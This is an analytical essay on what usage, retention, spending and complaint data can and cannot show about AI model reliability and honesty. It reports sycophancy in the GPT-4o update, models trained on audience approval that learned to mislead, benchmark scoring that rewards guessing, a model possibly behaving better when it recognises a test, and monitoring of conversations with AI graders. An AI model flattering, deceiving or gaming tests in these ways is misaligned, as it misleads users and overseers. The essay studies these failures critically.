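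Ranking models A and B by retention would give the wrong order even without lock-in or habit. If each user does 100 tasks a month and has a 10% chance of leaving after each failure they see, then after five months A would still have 61% of its users (0.999⁵⁰⁰) and B only 41% (0.9982⁵⁰⁰).

The study also counts people as retained if they come back in a later month, even after a gap. Like the account data on open and closed models, its retention measure gives light and heavy users equal weight and can count users who switch to a model's successor as having left.

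### Coming back and paying more

A person who tries a rival and returns has at least compared two models. Aubakirova and colleagues saw something like this among DeepSeek users. Among people who started using DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, activity fell, then rose again around the third month. Users who started with DeepSeek V3 0324 in July came back around the second month.

The researchers suggest that these people tested alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited them better. But a retention chart shows only that they came back. They may have finished one project and started another, or returned because the price had changed. Much of DeepSeek's traffic at the time was roleplay and casual chat, so some may have come back because they liked its stories. Even a careful comparison can miss hidden errors. Someone who tried B and returned to A because A seemed to fail less often would have chosen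 the less reliable model.

Spending on important work looks like a better signal, because buyers have more reason to pay for reliability when they expect errors to be expensive. Aubakirova and colleagues found that finance, health, academic work and marketing had low usage but cost more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens. They think people pay extra for accuracy and reliability in these tasks.

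That may be true of finance and health, but it fits marketing less well, and Demirer and colleagues found that legal users paid very low prices. The cost figures also include discounts for cached text. The researchers note that frequently repeated work benefits most from caching, so rarer work can look more expensive even when people use the same model for it. A buyer who pays extra for reliability shows only that they expect to get it.

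### Complaints that found real faults

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had become worse and less consistent. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the systems that ran its models. In spring 2026, three changes led to complaints about Claude Code.

| Problem | Started | Fixed or withdrawn | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Aug. 5, 2025 | From Sept. 4 | Up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests affected |
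| Wrongly configured servers | Aug. 25, 2025 | Sept. 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| Fault in a compiler | Aug. 25–26, 2025 | From Sept. 4 | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Mar. 4, 2026 | Apr. 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | Mar. 26, 2026 | Apr. 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
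| Instruction to write short answers | Apr. 16, 2026 | Apr. 20 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains why Anthropic took weeks to find the 2025 faults. The company's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures didn't show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where things had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on August 29, when a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody connected the two at first.

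The reports were confusing because the faults affected people very unevenly. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and once that happened, their next messages usually went there too. In the worst hour, 16% of messages went wrong. If each message had that chance of going wrong independently, about 83% of ten-message conversations would include at least one bad message. If each conversation instead stayed on one server, 16% of conversations would have every message affected and the other 84% would have no problem.

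Reliability also depended on where people bought the model. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service went to the wrong servers, and the figure for Google's was under 0.0004%. Two companies using the same Claude model could therefore have had very different experiences with it.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users for detailed reports that helped the company identify and isolate the bugs. But some of the complaints may have been about other problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, who said the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

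Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that customers use, but its staff didn't at first reproduce the 2026 problems in their own use or in evaluations. The fault that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour.

On April 14, before Anthropic published its findings, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had responded to complaints by pointing to the lower effort setting. That turned out to be only part of the explanation. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

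Cancellations are a form of revealed preference, so usage can respond to failures that people notice. But while complaints about "Claude" were accurate about the product, they were misleading about the model, because the problems were in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic says its API was not affected, so a developer who called the same models directly through the API would have had none of these problems.

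One fault also made customers use up their allowances faster. Anthropic believes that deleting the reasoning kept Claude Code from reusing cached text, so each request cost more to process. In a ranking by computing cost, that increase could have looked like higher demand even though the fault had made the tool worse.

### Why a usage share can miss the same faults

A model's token count can rise even while faults drive users away. Suppose that 30% of a model's users encounter a fault and 5% of those users leave for a rival. If all users do the same amount of work, the model loses 1.5% of its use, and a market share of 20% falls to 19.7%. According to Yicai Global's figures, OpenRouter's weekly traffic in mid-November 2026 was about 29 times what it had been a year earlier, or average growth of almost 7% a week. A model that grew at that rate but lost 1.5% of its use would still process about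 5% more tokens than the week before.

Complaints can reveal more because they describe what went wrong. A report of Chinese characters in an English answer gives an engineer something to look for, which a small drop in market share doesn't. But people complain mostly when something gets worse. If a model has always made errors on 5% of tasks, there may be no sudden rise in complaints, because its users have no better earlier version to compare it with. Complaint totals are also a poor way to rank models because they depend on how many customers a company has and how willing those customers are to complain.

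Complaints can also exaggerate a problem. OpenAI investigated growing complaints about Codex, its programming agent, around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the company had seen no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or its main product metrics. After a week of full-time work, the investigators hadn't found a large fault that could explain a steady decline. More people were using Codex, and using it more often, so complaints could have risen even if the failure rate hadn't.

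The team did find smaller problems. One bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Codex also got worse when it summarized a long conversation several times to make room for more text, and a growing share of sessions used such summaries.

The search may have missed another fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the programmer johnzfitch, traces a bug in the command-line version to a release on October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. johnzfitch reported the bug on January 8, 2026, with its cause and a way to reproduce it. This is one user's account, but it links to the public code changes, so others can check it. A report of a fault that others can reproduce is much stronger evidence than a general feeling that a model has become worse.

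Retention did help the Codex investigation assess hardware. The team modeled how hourly retention varied with the software version, the user's plan, the hardware and other features. The results gave some support to separate tests that had found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, so OpenAI removed those machines. Comparing hardware avoids much of the trouble with comparing companies. Users don't choose which machine handles their requests, so brand loyalty would affect both sides of the comparison in much the same way.

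### Signals within a session

Records of individual sessions can show trouble before a customer leaves. For example, a user who asks for the same thing three times is probably unhappy with the first two answers, although they might be exploring different designs. Retry counts are even harder to interpret when an agent retries by itself. OpenAI designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent, and in some sessions it repeated tasks with longer and longer time limits. An agent that gave up after one attempt would have fewer retries without being more reliable.

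Failed tool calls show up quickly and are easy to count. Codex changes files with the apply_patch tool, which rejects incorrect changes and lets the model try again. A log can record each rejection even if the user never sees it, so failed calls are a better signal than complaints for small mechanical errors. But the hosting company, rather than the model, may be at fault, and a successful call can still do the wrong thing. When Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning, users reported odd choices of tool. Those calls may have run without errors, so counting only failed calls could have missed the problem.

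Counting the accepted edits that developers later reverse comes closer to measuring lasting quality than counting acceptances alone. Accepting an edit shows only that it looked right at the time, while a reversal can reflect a fault that appeared days later. A simple count of reversals could still mislead, as the 2026 changes to Claude Code show. Anthropic reversed the change to the default effort because customers preferred more intelligence to more speed, so the count would have included a decision about a trade-off. It would have missed the deleted reasoning, the clearest bug of the three, because Anthropic fixed that with a new change.

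An observer could look for later repairs as well as reversals, but would have to distinguish repairs from ordinary development. The result would depend on how carefully people check the code. When Anthropic tested its automated code review on the change that had caused the bug, Claude Opus 4.7 found the problem when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. With a better reviewer, the same faulty edit might never have been accepted, or someone might have repaired it sooner.

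### Failures that don't affect the buyer's choice

Some failures are too rare for most customers to learn about from experience. If a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, a person who uses it for 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. If each disaster costs $100,000, these failures cost an average of $10 per task. If a rival model makes a $5 mistake once in 100 tasks, its mistakes cost an average of only 5 cents per task, but its customers see far more failures.

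Codex had a fault that could have caused this kind of failure. When it couldn't apply a change to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and recreated it. This usually worked, but the user could lose the file if something interrupted the agent after the deletion. Users would have learned very little about that risk from thousands of successful sessions.

Other failures harm people who didn't choose the model. Chen and Stratton found that colleagues have to review more AI-written code. Those colleagues can at least complain to the company that adopted the model, but a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may never learn that a model was involved. The employer sees a shorter list of candidates and has no obvious reason to switch models.

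Buyers may also know about errors but have little reason to care. Suppose a better model reduces the error rate from 3% to 1%, each error costs $50, and the better model costs 20 cents more per task. It prevents an average of $1 in losses per task, so a buyer who bears the full cost of errors should choose it. A buyer who bears only a tenth of that cost would save just 10 cents per task by using the better model, and will choose the cheaper one. The buyer would have to bear more than 20% of the losses for the better model to be worth buying. A contractor who gets paid on delivery, and whose client finds the errors months later, may bear almost none.

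## Can usage show that a model is honest?

Buyers who suffer all the consequences of a model's errors have a reason to prefer an honest model. That preference can affect usage only if buyers can tell which models are honest. People also often like to hear that they are right, and this competes with their preference for honesty.

### How a market could reward honesty

Many professionals check what a model tells them because false claims cost them money. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers had looked for the cases and couldn't find them. Lawyers who had never used ChatGPT then learned of the risk from news coverage.

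A model that accurately marks its uncertain claims is also worth paying for, because it saves readers time. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of them false, and each claim takes two minutes to check. A reader who can't tell which claims are doubtful needs 200 minutes to check them all. If the model marks 15 claims as uncertain, including nine of the false ones, the reader can check those 15 in 30 minutes and miss only one false claim.

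Reputation can protect customers who don't check anything. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that sellers keep their promises when cheating would cost them more in future profits than they gain from it now. In a simple version for AI, a company gains g by misleading a customer, who has a chance d of finding out. Each discovery drives away n customers, each worth F in future profits. Honesty then pays if:

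d × n × F > g

Suppose a company gains $30 (g) by misleading a customer and loses $600 (F) when a customer leaves. If only the misled customer leaves, honesty is more profitable when the chance of discovery is above 5%. If each discovery drives away 20 customers, a chance above 0.25% is enough, so a few careful users could keep the company honest with everyone else.

Usage is good evidence of a model's accuracy on claims that somebody can check. It is weaker evidence of honesty, because customers see what a model says but not what it internally represents as true. Suppose model A calls a bridge design safe because it made an arithmetic mistake, while model B calls it safe after its own calculation showed it was unsafe. The customer gets the same wrong answer from both. Customers who leave are reacting to inaccuracy, so even the choices of careful professionals give only indirect evidence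 of honesty.

A dishonest answer is much less likely to be discovered in some kinds of use than in others. In a court case, an opposing lawyer may check the answer, but nobody has that role when someone asks whether they were right in an argument with their sister. For questions like this, honesty is a credence quality, which means that users can't easily judge it even after they have the answer.

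### Early warnings from research

People's approval can reward false answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also examined the human judgments that companies used to train such assistants, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

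In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human feedback, then asked people to judge answers that were hard to check in the few minutes allowed. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People approved incorrect answers more often, by 24.1% on questions about long passages and 18.3% on programming problems.

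The models in both studies are now obsolete, and the evaluators in the second had less time than a careful professional would take. But human feedback still plays a central role in training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025, the problem appeared in a product with 500 million weekly users.

### The rise and removal of GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind most ChatGPT conversations. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fullest account of the update, describes several combined changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so training pushed the model toward answers that users approved of.

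Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval had been a way to measure the model. Once OpenAI trained the model partly to win that approval, high approval became weaker evidence that the model was good.

OpenAI had conflicting evidence before the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' concerns against the good results. It released the new version, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions turned out to be better evidence than the results,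 although nobody could have put them in a ranking.

According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, a version called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was, but agree that the data from users favored release. If the newspaper is right, sycophancy increased return visits as well as ratings, which would be direct evidence against using return visits as a sign of honesty. The article excerpted by The Decoder doesn't say how large the increase was.

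The update reached all users on April 25. OpenAI says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Users helped expose a fault that the A/B test had missed. The test may have missed it partly because A/B tests count preferences without weighing how serious the objections are. If 55 of 100 people prefer the new version and ten of the other 45 find it dangerous, the new version still wins 55 to 45. A public complaint with an example can alert a company to the problem even if most users are happy.

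In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when users eventually regret bad advice, but it won't if they never learn that the advice was bad.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and said it had made progress in minimizing sycophancy. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the protests that followed. Some users had depended on GPT-4o for work, while others described a personal loss. One wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that OpenAI also made GPT-5 more approachable.

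These protests are strong evidence that users were attached to GPT-4o, but they do little to show that people wanted a dishonest model. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier, so users were asking for a version less sycophantic than that update. OpenAI (2026) says they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. A model can be warm without saying anything false. Still, the protesters' loyalty and numbers couldn't show OpenAI whether GPT-4o gave them accurate advice.

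On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was still 800,000 people if it meant 0.1% of about 800 million weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

GPT-5.2 was the default, and most users couldn't choose GPT-4o because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't show that people had come to prefer a less sycophantic model. The default setting made demand for GPT-4o look tiny in January, after loud protests had made it look large in August.

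### Experiments on agreement

Usage of GPT-4o depended on many features besides sycophancy, including its tone and its status as the default model. An experiment can change how much an AI agrees with people while keeping most other things the same. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 48% more often than people did. They also took the user's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

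Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how sycophancy affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a written dilemma and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. One also varied how humanlike the reply sounded, and the other whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-round chat. The table shows the estimated effects, in points on seven-point scales.

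| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the answers | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemmas, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Written dilemmas, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, sycophantic answers left people more certain that they were right and more willing to use the same source again. The effects were smaller but still clear in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

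The results on trust bear most directly on honesty. Participants in the live chat rated the sycophantic AI 9% higher on moral trust, a measure that includes whether the AI "is truthful" and "has integrity". An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that people called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs objective about equally often, and didn't notice that the sycophantic one was simply taking their side. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply affected their judgment just as much.

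The experiments have an important weakness as evidence about honesty. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable, whatever had happened, so the critical version could be just as wrong as the sycophantic one. People may also have preferred the sycophantic version because they disliked being told off by the other. The experiments had no neutral version for comparison because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral answers as agreement.

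Participants also only said they were willing to return, and nobody recorded whether they did. The Decoder's account of the GPT-4o tests suggests that real users do return, so the two kinds of evidence support each other. The experiments isolate the effect of agreement, and the product tests reportedly observed what users did.

### What Claude users rated highly

Ratings from ordinary conversations point in a similar direction. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that includes two Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead a person to believe something false, adopt values that aren't their own or act against their values. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and Anthropic estimates that about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential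 to distort the user's beliefs. In a typical example, the user presented a speculative theory and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had more thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was the same across subjects, so it wasn't simply that people give higher ratings when they talk about relationships.

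When there were signs that users had actually acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had written for them, they often expressed regret, and their conversations had below-average ratings. But users who appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A user can see how someone reacts to a message and regret sending it, but has no reason to regret a belief they still think is true.

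This evidence is observational. Only some users rate conversations, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier also makes mistakes. Even so, it is hard to see how a company could use ratings to detect false beliefs if the people who hold them are satisfied.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training to imitate human judgments. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, then selected the answers the preference model scored highest. This didn't change the share of potentially harmful answers much, so the preference model's scores didn't favor such answers, as users apparently did, but didn't filter them out either.

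### Training a model to win an audience

Customers' choices can change future models as well as determine which current ones succeed, because companies train their next models to do whatever won customers last time. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Their prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

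For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 different people, who each commented on their reactions and chose a favorite. The researchers trained the model to write more like the winning messages and, in one version, to also predict the comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows results for the version trained on comments too.

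| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
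| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six cases, the trained model was both more popular and more often deceptive. One pitch said a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. An audience that sees only the two messages can't tell which details are invented.

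The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama, so the trade-off was less neat than the abstract suggests. The 14.0% rise also started from a low base, with misrepresentation going from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches.

Lying can't explain most of the gain in sales. Llama's share of contests won rose by 5.9 percentage points, but the extra misrepresentation affected only 0.32% of its pitches, so it could have added at most about 0.3 points. Most of the gain probably came from something harmless, such as livelier writing, with a few more false claims as a side effect. Customers in a real market could therefore reward good writing and end up with a less honest model.

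Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou didn't test the other tasks or Qwen with real people. On social media, Llama's disinformation fell as its popularity rose, so competition for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest.

### More engagement, less benefit

Even people who know what is good for them may use a product more than they want to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of this in which each user has an impulsive side that responds to whatever is tempting now and a deliberate side that considers long-term benefits. A company that sees only behavior can't tell which side caused a click.

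A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose the user's deliberate side decides whether to open a chatbot, and after each answer the impulsive side sends another message with probability p. The average visit then has 1/(1 − p) messages. If each message has a benefit of v after subtracting the value of the user's time, the average total benefit of a visit is v/(1 − p).

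| Chatbot | Benefit per message (v) | Chance of continuing (p) | Messages per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Flattering | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Very flattering | −1 | 0.8 | 5 | −5 |

The flattering chatbot gets two and a half times as many messages as the frank one but helps the user less. A company that tried both would see much higher engagement with the flattering one and might conclude that it left users better off.

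Usage can still provide a warning in the last row, where the deliberate side expects a loss of 5. The user won't open the very flattering chatbot at all, so its usage will collapse. But this works only if the user knows the true benefit. Someone whose chatbot has talked them out of an apology may count the pleasant conversation and not the damaged friendship. They might put the benefit per message at 1 when it is really −1, and keep coming back. They may not want to stop because they don't know the dishonest model is harming them, unlike people who use it on impulse more than they would like.

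OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent because a user's deliberate side has more influence over whether to open an app than over when to stop using it. In the example, though, a user could return just as often to the flattering chatbot as to the frank one, since a visit to either benefits them.

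### Tests that reward guessing

Testers can check statements that users can't, but many tests have rewarded models for being dishonest about their uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so a model gets the best expected score by always guessing.

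In results that OpenAI published with the paper, two of its models had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects this score from answering:

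p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering then has an expected score of 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure and −0.6 points for one that is 60% sure, so the less confident model should say that it doesn't know.

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, uses a similar idea. In its own scoring, a correct answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining to answer scores zero, which corresponds to a t of 50%. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. By this rule, o4-mini's SimpleQA results would score −51 and GPT-5 thinking mini's would score −4.

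A test of whether a model admits ignorance measures only part of honesty. A model that gives a wrong answer it represents as true is making a mistake, not lying. A model can also answer every question on the test correctly and still deceive a user who asks for help selling something.

### Testing for lies

The MASK benchmark tries to separate lies from mistakes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced it in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). The test has three steps:

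1. Ask the model neutral questions about a fact, in several ways, to find out what it consistently represents as true.
2. Put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as writing publicity for a company with a scandal to hide.
3. Compare the two answers. A contradiction counts as a lie, even if the model's original belief was wrong.

A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so under pressure, passes the honesty part of the test and fails the accuracy part. None of the 30 models in the original study was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, although some of the other responses were evasions rather than lies. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

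MASK comes much closer than usage figures to measuring honesty as a separate quality, because it compares what a model says with what it represents as true. But it infers the latter from consistent answers to neutral questions, which are only indirect evidence. Some people would also say that a model writing false publicity on request is playing a role rather than lying, though the publicity could still mislead readers. And a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would with a real customer.

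Tests also miss problems their designers didn't think to include, as OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-4o missed sycophancy. The measure used by Cheng and colleagues could have helped, since it doesn't depend on whether users like the answers. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Honesty tests are better than usage at finding the kinds of dishonesty they cover, but users sometimes find others.

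### Honesty scores beside spending

If buyers reward honesty, models with better honesty scores should tend to get more use. A small comparison is possible for late 2025, when Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience results for new models from the three companies that led Menlo Ventures' estimates of business spending. All three models now have successors, so the figures apply to last year's market.

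| Model, November 2025 | AA-Omniscience score | Correct answers | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Company's share of business spending on model APIs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 10 | 43% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 2 | 35% | 51% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 13 | 53% | 88% | 21% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining. GPT-5.1 answered the fewest correctly and declined most often.

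The scores and spending shares show no clear relationship. Google had the highest overall score but the smallest share of spending. Google also ranked last in willingness to admit ignorance, which matches its spending rank, but OpenAI and Anthropic were in the opposite order in the two rankings. With only three companies, two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well half the time. The spending also covers all of each company's models over a longer period, while the scores cover one model per company.

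Over the following year, Google's share fell and Anthropic's rose, according to estimates by an investor in Anthropic. Buyers may have left Google because its model guessed too often, but prices and newer models could also have moved the shares. A business that chose Claude to write code would have added to Anthropic's share even if it never asked Claude factual questions like those in AA-Omniscience.

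## What would make usage data sound evidence about alignment?

A company's use of a model produces two kinds of data: the amount of use, counted in money, tokens or requests, and the record of what people asked and what the model did. If the model lied instead of telling the truth, the record would usually be different, but the amount of use could be the same.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) is an example of what usage records can add. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and estimated that 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's rules on election integrity. The smallest figure is the least certain. If the 250,000 conversations were a random sample of US use, 0.002% would be five conversations, and a true rate half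 or twice as high could have produced the same count.

### How software reads conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, lawsuits and employers' plans, so companies can't simply have staff read everything. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's alternative, a system in which Claude does the reading. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

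1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each group, based on a sample of its members.
4. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
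5. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse without seeing the conversations.

In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues checked the results partly by hand and partly with artificial conversations whose topics they already knew.

| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary match the conversation? | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
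| Does the conversation belong in its group? | 5,904 assignments | About 97% correct |
| Does the system find the right broad topic? | 19,476 artificial conversations on ordinary topics | 94% correct |
| Does it do so for harmful topics? | 19,488 artificial conversations | 84% correct |
| Do its scores for harmfulness match people's? | 200 real conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 |

Accuracy was lowest on harmful topics, where a study of alignment would need it most. Part of the drop may come from the test, because some harmful categories overlapped and Claude tended to avoid writing realistic examples. The system used Claude 3 models, so newer ones should make fewer mistakes. But deciding whether an answer was honest is harder than deciding whether it was about tax, and the error rate for honesty needs to be measured separately.

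Small error rates have a large effect when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model deceives users in 0.1% of conversations. A grader, meaning a model that labels the behavior, catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it flags 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones. The apparent rate is 1.089%, almost 11 times the true one. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

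true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%. But if the analyst thinks the false-positive rate is 1.1% when it is really 1%, the result is below zero. A company that publishes a deception rate therefore also needs to publish its grader's error rates, measured on similar conversations.

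AI graders can also find faults that users miss. OpenAI used them to examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Some of the violations seemed imperceptible to users. Worsening mood is a useful guide to where to look first, but most violations may be in other conversations. If the user's mood gets worse in a tenth of conversations and violations are twice as common in those, the other nine-tenths contain 82% of all violations.

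### Who controls the record, and who is missing from it

*We still don't know how people are really using AI* (August 2026) quoted the AI researcher Anka Reuel on companies' reports about their own users: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that partly answers this criticism. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions, and Claude answered them about roughly 250,000 conversations per team. The Stanford team looked at how much depends on Claude's answers, which usage shares can't show. It found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

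The outside teams received only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic's staff reviewed every description first. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the descriptions in each study. Its contracts allow the teams to publish unflattering findings, so the teams were fairly free to choose their questions and conclusions, but they couldn't check Claude's answers against the conversations.

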